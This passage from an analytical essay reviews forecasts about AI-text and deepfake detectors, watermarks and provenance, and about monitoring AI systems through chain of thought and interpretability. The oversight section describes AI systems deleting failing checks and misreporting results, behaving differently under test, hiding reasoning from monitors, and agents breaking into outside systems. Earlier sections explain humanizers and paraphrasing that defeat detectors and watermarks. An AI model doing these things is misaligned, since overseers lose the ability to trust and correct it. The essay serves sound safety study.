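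Schnell argues that the two results do not conflict. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the sources become more alike, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how more evidence helps if some difference remains. Neither result can show whether the detectors now on sale will work next year, because that depends on the text that models actually produce.

### Results on unedited text

By 2025, several tests showed that some people and at least one program could recognize ordinary AI text very reliably. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to judge 300 articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by AI. Those who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, did about as well as guessing. Five people who often used them for writing did much better, and their majority vote misclassified only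 one article.

The experts noticed words that AI often uses, such as "crucial", as well as formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Individual experts were less dependable than the group. One caught almost every article by the earlier models but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model. At $2 per person per article, five opinions cost $10. A magazine could pay that to check a doubtful story, but a website could not pay it for every comment.

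Among the automatic detectors, only Pangram, a commercial product, came close to the experts' accuracy. Jabarian and Imas got a similar result when they tested detectors on 1,992 human passages, ranging from restaurant reviews to novel excerpts, and matching passages by four language models. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of any model's passages. Two competitors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%.

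Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that worked best for each detector in each genre, which users could not easily do themselves. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. But they report that Pangram's results on medium and long passages also held up at thresholds they set in other ways. All three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, although Pangram lost the least.

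Tests in 2026 confirmed the low error rates on unedited text. Epoch AI tested detectors on passages of about 500 words by 99 authors who had published before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. The three detectors missed at most two of the 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a basic prompt. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that a later version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from before ChatGPT, but caught only about 71% of AI text in languages other than English.

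Some of these tests are too small to support precise claims. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, but 200 texts without an error are compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%. Detectors also give conflicting results on real material more often than their test scores might suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two detectors on 500 news articles that Pangram had labeled as AI and 500 it had labeled as human. GPTZero labeled 118 of them differently, and nearly all of those were articles that Pangram had labeled as AI and GPTZero labeled as human. At least one detector must have been wrong about each of the 118, unless a person and an AI system had both worked on the article.

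### Edited and disguised text

Detectors do much worse when AI rewrites human text or when somebody tries to hide that AI wrote it. Epoch AI tested a simple way to evade detection by giving each model five passages by a real author and asking for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to recognize as AI-generated, and Pangram missed nearly half of Gemini's scientific imitations.

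A detector can also fail because a company releases a new model, even if nobody is trying to evade detection. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and had 23 models reduce each one to its key points and write it again. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and dated from June 2023 to August 2026.

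The researchers trained their own detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on its next one, with the detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. For 18 of the 20 new models, the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewritten abstracts. But they caught only 27% of GPT-5's and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Those two models differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary.

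Retraining solved only part of the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught at least 98% of every model's rewrites but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged fewer than 1% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram made the same trade-off. It flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but its miss rate for rewritten abstracts ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Rewrites by newer models were not significantly harder for it to detect than those by older ones. This is evidence against the forecast that detection will become steadily harder as models improve, although a single release can still defeat a detector.

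Given these figures, a flag from Pangram is much more informative than the absence of one. If Muse-Glimmer had rewritten 1,000 of 10,000 abstracts, Pangram would flag about 202 of them and about 2 of the 9,000 human ones, so 99% of its flags would be right, but it would miss nearly 800 rewritten abstracts. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to screen one category of submissions and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review. If Pangram is as accurate on whole papers as on abstracts, all or nearly all of the 178 contained AI writing, and many other papers with AI writing may have passed.

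A detector cannot show who supplied the ideas in a paper, so it cannot settle whether the authors deserved rejection. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used a Gemini model to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results, depending on when the originals had appeared, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The researchers regard this as a danger to honest writers who use AI to polish their work. But they also instructed the model to make the prose sound more human, so the result may not apply to students who only use AI to correct their grammar.

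Karr and colleagues then ran the AI-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewords AI text to get past detectors. Pangram and GPTZero missed at least 96% of the reworded abstracts. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against another humanizer, StealthGPT. The two studies used different kinds of text and different versions of Pangram, so their findings do not necessarily conflict, but a detector's success against one humanizer is weak evidence that it will succeed against another. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the reworded abstracts kept their meaning, so they may be unusable for an evader who needs accurate text.

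Pangram's results depend far more on how someone produced the AI text than on its false positive rate, which was low in every test:

| Test of Pangram | How the AI text was made | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Written to match a human passage | 0–2% |
| Epoch AI | Written from a basic prompt | 0% |
| Epoch AI | Written in a particular author's style | 10% |
| Karr and colleagues | Human abstract with improved prose | 20–36% |
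| Nakajima and Mizuno | Human abstract reduced to key points and rewritten | 6.5–79.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | AI-written abstract put through a humanizer | 97–99% |

Free detectors show the same pattern. *Humanized but Still True?* cites a test in which two of them caught 91% to 94% of text that AI had written directly, but only 15% to 31% of human text that AI had rewritten.

Sadasivan and colleagues were right about evasion. In 2023 they had a program paraphrase AI text up to five times, which reduced the detection rate of one of OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors from 100% to 60% at a 1% false positive rate. They also expected better models to make even ordinary AI text hard to detect, but that has not happened so far.

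### Images and video

Image and video detectors have also done much better in laboratories than on real-world material. In Facebook's contest, the best program on the public test clips classified 83% correctly. On clips the organizers kept secret, a different program won with 65%. The contestants had tuned their programs to the kinds of fakes they had seen.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested detectors on deepfakes that people had posted online in 2024. The collection included 45 hours of video, 56 hours of audio and nearly 2,000 images, in 52 languages. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Commercial detectors did better, as they do with text, but were less accurate than forensic experts.

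Social media services shrink and compress the images and videos people upload, which blurs the faint patterns that many detectors look for. Filming a screen or cropping a picture removes more of these patterns, and people often do this without intending to deceive a detector. Copying does not change text, so text detectors do not have this problem.

A forensic expert can also use evidence from outside the file, such as where the video first appeared and whether anyone else filmed the event. Li seems to have expected that experts would come to need such evidence. Futurism reports that in 2019 he was working with Hany Farid, a specialist in faked images, on an approach that "assumes that deepfakes will be perfect".

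### Watermarks

If AI companies cooperate, a detector can look for a watermark, which is a hidden pattern that an AI system adds to its output. The detector then does not have to rely on accidental differences between human and AI content.

In the best-known method for text, the system uses the preceding word and a secret key to divide its vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then favors green words. The lists change with every word, so readers notice nothing. Anyone with the key can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones by chance and rarely more than 120. A system that chooses green words 70% of the time will use about 140.

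The inventors of this method reported that it caught 99.8% of AI texts with 1% false positives. Rewording removes the watermark, because the new words are green only by chance. When Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased watermarked passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well.

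The same researchers also made human text look watermarked. They collected a large amount of a system's output, learned which words it favored, and could then write passages that the detector attributed to the system. Someone could use this method to make a company's AI system appear to have produced offensive text.

Watermarks also depend on companies' willingness to use them. By 2023 OpenAI had a working text watermark, but in a company survey nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a competitor did not. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that OpenAI held back a detection tool partly because it might harm people who write in English as a second language. Google watermarks text and images from its own models. An evader can avoid watermarks altogether by running a freely available model that doesn't add them.

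### Signed provenance and the EU's rules

Provenance can also come from a cryptographic signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for these signatures. A camera or an AI system attaches a signed record of how it made a file, and editing programs can add their own entries. If someone changes the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches.

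A signature of this kind can show that a photograph came from a particular camera, but not that the scene was genuine, since someone could photograph a screen. It is also easy to remove. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with a signed record to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. As long as most genuine pictures have no signed record, a missing one does not prove that a picture is fake. Signatures are therefore more useful to a news agency that wants to prove its photographs are real than to a viewer who suspects that a video is fake.

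The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognize it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. The requirement does not cover systems that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user wrote, so it exempts some of the AI-polished text that is hardest for detectors and teachers to classify.

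The Act originally set a starting date of August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. The following month, the first draft of a voluntary code of practice called for companies to combine several kinds of marks because no single kind was sufficient. Regulators can enforce the law against companies that sell AI systems in Europe, but they have little power over someone who removes the marks or uses a modified model at home.

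### Who is pessimistic now

Many experts still expect detectors to lose, but they mean different things by losing. Tewari, a statistics professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way to identify AI text* (2025) that detectors are "unlikely to gain a lasting upper hand". He reasons that detectors must be public to be useful, which lets evaders practise on them, and that retraining always lags behind new models. He also writes that detection tools will never be perfect, which is almost certainly true but would be true of any test.

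In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, published on Schneier on Security in February 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe magazines, courts and employers that receive more AI-written material than they can read. They think it unlikely that any editor or technology can keep telling human writing from AI writing, and expect magazines that want only human work to rely on authors they trust. They don't say when they expect this to happen.

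*Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that Schneier and Sanders use as an example, provides mixed evidence. It stopped accepting stories in 2023 because so many were AI-written, then later reopened, saying it could adequately separate AI-written stories from human-written ones. Schneier and Sanders say nobody knows how long or how well this will work, but the magazine has stayed open to submissions from strangers, so their operational prediction has not yet come true there.

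Other academics object to how people use detectors, and better accuracy on unedited text would not answer their objections. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) accepts that Pangram can be highly accurate on a test collection but disputes that its percentages show a text's origin in every context. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) makes a similar point in its title. To enforce a rule that allows polishing but forbids AI-written reviews, a detector must tell the two apart, which is harder than detecting that AI was involved.

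Jabarian and Imas report results that are among the most favorable to detectors, but they do not expect those results to last. They predict a continuing arms race between detectors, language models and humanizers, and recommend regular public audits, like the stress tests regulators run on banks.

The most confident optimists about detection are companies that sell detectors. Pangram's *Will AI Ever Be Truly Undetectable?* (2026) answers no and predicts that, over the next five years, humanizers will stop improving, watermarks will fail, and detection services will become as standard as antivirus software. The company also says its product catches over 90% of humanized text. Four months later, Karr and colleagues reported the opposite for one humanizer and a version of Pangram from earlier in the year.

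*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) claimed 99% accuracy when many people thought reliable detection was impossible. Pangram had a commercial interest in the claim, but independent tests of unedited text have since supported a figure close to it. Pangram argues more broadly that AI will always be detectable because algorithms cannot match human experience and emotion. But a detector looks for differences in wording, not for experience or emotion, and a company could train a model to remove those differences.

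## Oversight of AI systems

Unlike a teacher trying to find out who wrote a suspicious essay, a company that develops an AI system knows where the output comes from, but needs to find out whether the system is deceiving its users, pursuing a goal nobody gave it, or behaving differently when tested. One incident can involve all three. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to repair a program until it passes a set of automatic checks, and the agent deletes the checks that fail and reports that the program works. The agent has pursued the wrong goal and misled the programmer. If it does this only when nobody seems to be watching, tests before release won't reveal the problem.

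Developers call a detector for such conduct a monitor. It is often another AI model, and it can use the system's behavior, written reasoning and internal activity as evidence.

### Behavior, written reasoning and internal activity

Developers can test what an AI system tells users and what it does on a computer in thousands of situations, but good behavior is weak evidence that the system is not deceptive, since a deceptive system would also try to behave well in tests. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such testing to trying to find out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

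Most leading models also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models misbehave, they often describe what they are doing openly in these steps. In one example, a model wrote that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website. A monitor with access only to the transfer might have classified it as an ordinary payment.

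The design of these models gives some reason to expect this openness. Nearly all of them are Transformers, networks that pass each token of text through a fixed stack of layers. Results move only from earlier layers to later ones. To get a late result back to an early layer, the model has to write a token and then read it. If a network has 100 layers and each does one step, it can do at most 100 steps in a row before it must write something down. A calculation with 1,000 consecutive steps would require it to write about ten tokens, and probably far more, because a single token holds little information.

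Korbak and colleagues acknowledged the gaps in this argument. Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, people may not understand the text, and it may leave out the incriminating part. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning out of habit, even when they don't need to, and this could change. Some harmful actions may also require very little reasoning.

Internal activity consists of activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what these numbers mean. It could help expose a deceptive system, which can write whatever its overseers want to read but would probably have much more trouble disguising its own calculations. A probe is a simple tool for this, a small classifier trained to recognize activations that accompany something specific, such as a false statement. Researchers also use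 more ambitious methods to try to list all the concepts a model uses. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million in one of its medium-sized models, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. By that estimate, the list was at most about 3% complete.

### Amodei's aim and Nanda's doubts

In the same 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. He also said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He was optimistic partly because of an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams looked for it. More than one team found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools.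 Amodei also had a commercial interest, since he expected interpretability to give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied soon afterwards in a personal capacity. He had once believed interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards, but now expected no current approach to do so for superintelligent systems. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable".

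Nanda's main reasons were that it is hard to measure what researchers' tools miss, and that it is much harder to show that a model contains no deception than to find evidence of it. The tools describe a model's activity with some error, and nobody has a correct description to compare them with. To rule out deception, researchers would have to decide whether understanding 99% of the model was enough, or 99.99%. A sufficiently capable system might also learn to keep its calculations unreadable to the tools in use. Nanda was not very confident in his forecast, and he made an exception for breakthroughs by huge numbers of future AI researchers.

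The two men disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. A tool that found 80% of the problems in 2027 models would achieve Amodei's aim and still fall far short of 99.9% on a superintelligent system. Amodei's aim is hard to score because nobody can count undiscovered problems. In a fair test, independent researchers might plant 100 different flaws in current models. They would then count how many of the flaws other teams found with interpretability tools, and how often those teams reported a flaw in a model that had none.

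### What interpretability could do by December 2026

Two of the leading interpretability teams have since given up full explanation of models as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025) announced that a Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. It explains that the team had long aimed to understand fully how models work, but found this difficult and now favors research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. These decisions are evidence that researchers will not reach a full explanation, but a team could detect most problems without one.

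Translating internal activity into text has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly trained one copy of a language model to describe a set of activations in text and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. But it does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a fluent description could still be partly wrong.

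The researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and found cases in which the model had apparently recognized a test without saying so. Other methods supported this interpretation. Someone who read only the model's words might have taken its good behavior in those tests as evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use. Nanda had suggested in 2025 that interpretability could help with this problem. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said Anthropic's earlier work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an important influence on his thinking.

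Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read the translations did better than those that could not. As in the exercise Amodei described, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the flaw. Flaws that arise by accident in training may be harder to recognize.

Anthropic runs monitors built on such translations in its working systems, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If "by 2027" meant the start of the year, Anthropic has less than a month left and will almost certainly miss its aim. If it meant the end, the company has a year to turn a supplementary tool into one that reliably finds most problems. It could succeed, but the evidence suggests it probably won't.

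Nanda had also recommended combining several imperfect methods, with probes that use few resources triggering checks that use more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that similarly starts with probes of internal activity, then uses an AI reviewer, then an AI agent that investigates, and eventually people.

How much such layers help depends on how a developer connects them. Suppose a probe and a reviewer each catch 90% of harmful actions, wrongly flag 1% of innocent ones, and make unrelated errors. If both examine every action and either can raise an alarm, together they catch 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flag about 2% of innocent ones. If the reviewer sees only what the probe has flagged, they wrongly flag 0.01% but catch only 81%. The second arrangement requires much less reviewing, but the reviewer cannot catch harmful actions that the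 probe missed.

### How long will reasoning stay readable?

Korbak's co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several research institutes. They called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and described four ways in which developers could lose it:

- Models might drift away from ordinary English if training rewards only correct results.
- Training that also rewards "good" reasoning, for instance for being short or inoffensive, might teach a model to leave out its real reasons.
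- Training a model's final answers to look good might have the same effect less directly, because the same network produces both the answers and the reasoning.
- New designs might let models do long calculations without writing anything.

The paper gives no date or probability, and a warning that something "may be fragile" cannot strictly turn out false. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* repeated the warning on behalf of the AI industry and added that commercial pressure could also end the opportunity to monitor chains of thought.

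In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, the fictional leading company adopts "neuralese" in March 2027. Neuralese consists of long lists of numbers that people cannot read, and it replaces much of the models' written reasoning or adds substantially to it. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts instead that language models will still be using text.

### What developers measured in 2026

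OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's fuller technical document called the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Astra sometimes avoided detection when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

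The results under instruction show only what Astra can do. Inferring from them that it will deceive its overseers would be the kind of inference Herley criticized in computer security, from what can happen to what will happen. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol did.

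A drop in flags is harder to interpret when a model's behavior also becomes harder to monitor. Suppose Sol and Astra each seriously misbehave in 100 tasks. If a monitor catches 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, because Astra's reasoning reveals less, the number of flags falls by half even though the behavior is unchanged. Astra probably did improve, since OpenAI's monitors also see what a model does and the company's other evaluations also suggest an improvement, but the number of flags cannot show by how much.

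In a related finding from Anthropic, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic has also described an internal "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. These findings are more credible because both companies had commercial reasons to play them down.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on models' written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They have also become much more capable when they don't write out their reasoning.

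Pachocki was one of Korbak's co-authors, and his first cause resembles the training pressure they described. They had mentioned the other two as limitations of the method, outside their list of four. The decline came despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent it. The company avoids training the reasoning itself, and it hid the reasoning of its first such model from users largely to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable. The warning was therefore right about the direction of change, though what models write is still a good source of information for monitoring.

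New designs may have played only a small part so far. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets the model run the same layers more than once before it writes a token. Two passes through 100 layers, for example, would allow 200 steps between tokens instead of 100. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki's reply that the depth of Astra's calculations was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The article describes the design as a step toward more hidden reasoning and discusses how large the step is. A developer could make that step larger later by adding more passes.

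Astra still writes its reasoning in text, so it does not fulfil the neuralese forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review of the group's own scenario, found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario assumed. At that pace, the 23 months from the scenario's publication to March 2027 would become about 35, which moves neuralese to early 2028. This estimate is rough because companies could decide against neuralese even if it worked well. They could also adopt it privately, and outsiders might then not know whether the forecast had come true.

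One of the scenario's claims about interpretability was that the techniques available in late 2025 would not be advanced enough to show conclusively whether a model's honesty was robust. This was correct, though fairly easy to predict a few months ahead.

| Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: interpretability cannot yet establish whether a model is robustly honest | Late 2025 | Resolved: true |
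| Amodei: interpretability reliably detects most model problems (an aim) | 2027 | Leaning false |
| Amodei: interpretability reliably diagnoses very advanced AI | 2030–2035 | Open |
| Nanda: current approaches won't give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence | No date | Open |
| Korbak and colleagues: readable reasoning may be lost as a safeguard | No date | Leaning true: weaker, but still useful |
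| *AI 2027*: neuralese replaces or substantially adds to written reasoning | March 2027 | Leaning false for that date |
| *My AI Predictions for 2027*: models still reason in text | 2027 | Leaning true |

### Access for outside evaluators

Most of the evidence behind these verdicts comes from the companies whose models are being judged. Twitter had a similar advantage in access to evidence when people argued about how many of its accounts were bots. Outside evaluators could help, but their findings carry less weight if a company controls what they see and publish.

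METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had relied entirely on the company's report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and their conclusions did not change.

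Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future work. Later forecasts about oversight would be much easier to score if evaluators with this access measured how often monitors miss planted flaws and repeated the test on each new model.

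### How oversight differs from the other contests

A spam filter classifies messages from strangers, but AI developers train the system they are trying to check. They can see its internal activity. They can also give it the same task 1,000 times, change one detail that makes the task look like a test, and compare the results. Nanda suggested questioning many copies of a model separately and looking for inconsistencies. Developers can also plant flaws, so they know the right answers, which researchers studying Twitter bots did not. But planted flaws test a monitor only against problems somebody thought of. Similarly, researchers tested image-classification defences that were later broken against attacks poorly suited to those defences.

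These advantages help only if developers use them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring was not running at the time, so Henry rejects a physicist's claim that the incident proves monitoring does not work. OpenAI's statement is only weak evidence that monitoring does work, because the company made it after learning what had happened.

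The investigation was also limited. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no indication in the published reports that anyone had examined the model's internal activity.

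Training can also make a model harder to oversee. If developers reward a model whenever a monitor finds nothing wrong, they may teach it to behave well or to misbehave less visibly, and they cannot tell which from the monitor's results. Spammers had to discover for themselves what a filter would miss, but an AI developer could accidentally train a system to evade its monitor. OpenAI therefore tries not to train the reasoning that its monitors read. However, Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that supervising a model's reasoning could make some systems considerably safer.

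False alarms often do less harm in AI oversight than in other detection contests. A developer can often discard a flagged action and have the model try again, while wrongly flagging a student's essay can harm an innocent person. Developers can therefore accept a false positive rate that would be unacceptable in a school. But if only one action in a million is harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions still raises about 1,000 false alarms for each harmful action.

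The system may also become more capable than the people who check it. Email users could tell a filter's designers which messages were spam, and people could judge whether an altered picture still showed a cat. People may not be able to judge as confidently whether an advanced system's research plan is sound or contains a deliberate flaw. Pachocki writes that it is already becoming harder to tell exactly how capable the models are, and he expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence people have in monitoring.

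A 1% miss rate is excellent for a spam filter but can be too high for a monitor that must catch every irreversible action an AI system attempts. If the system made 100 such attempts, a monitor with a 99% chance of catching each one would have only a 37% chance of catching them all. Raising that to 99% would require a 99.99% chance of catching each one. Oversight is easier when early attempts do little damage, because catching one can expose a problem that every copy of the model shares. A monitor that caught only half of such attempts would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing ten in a row. Both calculations assume that misses are independent, but copies of one model may all misbehave in the same way, so a monitor that misses the first attempt may also miss the other nine.

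## Which kinds of prediction came true

Across the seven contests, 32 predictions were specific enough to judge, at least provisionally. They are not a random sample, because bold forecasts attract more attention than modest ones, and someone else might judge some of them differently.

| Case | Year | Forecaster | Claim | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 2002 | Graham, programmer | Content filters can keep stopping spam | Technical | Partly true |
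| Spam | 2002 | Graham, programmer | Good filters will make spammers stop sending | Societal | False |
| Spam | 2002 | Bowers, commentator | Bayesian filters will stop working within a year of wide use | Operational | False |
| Spam | 2004 | Gates, executive | Spam will be solved in two years | Operational | True only if tolerable inboxes count |
| Spam | 2004 | Gates, executive | Charging senders will become the dominant defence | Operational | False |
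| Spam | 2004 | Laurie and Clayton, researchers | A puzzle on every email is unworkable | Operational | True, though nobody tested it directly |
| CAPTCHAs | 2003 | Von Ahn and colleagues, researchers | Breaking a CAPTCHA will require a useful advance in AI | Technical | False |
| CAPTCHAs | About 2005 | Microsoft's designers | Programs will pass a new text test at most once in 10,000 attempts | Technical | False |
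| CAPTCHAs | 2007 | Elson and colleagues, designers | Programs will pass Asirra at most once in 54,000 attempts | Technical | False |
| CAPTCHAs | 2014 | Bursztein and colleagues, researchers | Solvers will combine separating and recognizing letters | Technical | True |
| Malware | 1992 | McAfee, vendor | Michelangelo has infected 5 million computers | Societal | False |
| Malware | 1992 | Rutstein, researcher | Michelangelo has infected at most 10,000 | Societal | About right |
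| Malware | 1992 | McAfee, vendor | The Mutation Engine will be a nightmare | Technical | False |
| Malware | 1992 | Solomon, vendor | The Mutation Engine is not a threat | Technical | True |
| Malware | 1992 | Kephart and White, IBM researchers | Virus incidents will grow more slowly | Societal | True |
| Malware | 1994 | IBM researchers | Boot viruses will increase and file viruses decline | Societal | True |
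| Malware | 1997 | Nachenberg, vendor's researcher | Polymorphic viruses are under control | Technical | True |
| Malware | 2007 | Moser and colleagues, researchers | Static analysis alone may not be enough | Technical | True |
| Malware | 2014 | Dye, vendor | Antivirus "is dead" | Operational | False if taken literally |
| Adversarial examples | 2015–2020 | Designers of 33 defences | The defence will withstand attack | Technical | 2 of 33 held up |
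| Adversarial examples | 2017 | Lu and colleagues, researchers | Altered signs will not fool a moving car's classifier | Technical | False |
| Adversarial examples | 2017 | Lu and colleagues, researchers | Drivers need not worry | Societal | Roughly true so far |
| Adversarial examples | 2021 | Paid forecasters | Robust accuracy will reach 70.4% by June 2022 | Technical | Too high, but inside the 90% interval |
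| Bots | 2014 | Ferrara and colleagues, researchers | An arms race like the one over spam will follow | Technical | True, but easy to predict |
| AI content | 2018 | Crootof, law researcher | A deepfake will disrupt an election campaign that year | Societal | False |
| AI content | 2019 | Li, researcher | Perfect deepfakes are 6 to 12 months away | Technical | False |
| AI content | 2019 | OpenAI, developer | AI text will become harder to detect as models grow | Technical | False so far for unedited text |
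| AI content | 2023 | Sadasivan and colleagues, researchers | Rewording will get AI text past detectors | Technical | True |
| AI content | 2024 | Pangram, vendor | Its detector is 99% accurate | Technical | About right for unedited text |
| Oversight | 2025 | *AI 2027*, scenario | Interpretability will not yet establish robust honesty by late 2025 | Technical | True |
| Oversight | 2025 | Korbak and colleagues, researchers | Readable reasoning may be lost as a safeguard | Technical | Leaning true |
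| Oversight | 2025 | Amodei, executive | Interpretability will detect most model problems by 2027 | Technical | Leaning false |

Social bots supply only one entry because nobody could count them reliably.

### Would a defence hold?

Forecasters who expected a particular defence to fail did better overall than those who expected it to hold, but most of the difference comes from CAPTCHAs and adversarial examples. Designers of image-classifier defences were wrong 31 times out of 33, and both of Microsoft's CAPTCHAs were broken. In the other contests, the two groups did about equally well. Solomon and Nachenberg were right that scanners could cope with polymorphic viruses, and Pangram was about right on unedited text. Bowers, McAfee and OpenAI underestimated detectors.

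The pessimists had an advantage partly because a defence has to withstand every attacker, and one successful attack is enough to show that it can fail. It is also safer to predict that somebody will break a defence that never changes than that a company will be unable to repair one. An attacker could study a published image classifier for months after its designers had moved on to other work, whereas Solomon and Nachenberg were describing products whose makers kept updating them.

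A forecaster's commercial interest did not reliably predict accuracy. McAfee and Dye were wrong, but the vendors who made narrow claims about what detectors could do were mostly right. The academic designers of image defences, who usually had no product to sell, had the worst record.

### Would a service become unusable?

Bowers expected filters to stop protecting inboxes and Dye declared antivirus dead, but both were wrong. Schneier and Sanders's more recent forecast about magazines has not come true yet. Laurie and Clayton correctly judged that requiring a puzzle for every email would obstruct ordinary senders, but they were judging a proposal, so no company had a working service to keep running. These cases are weak evidence because few people made forecasts that could be scored.

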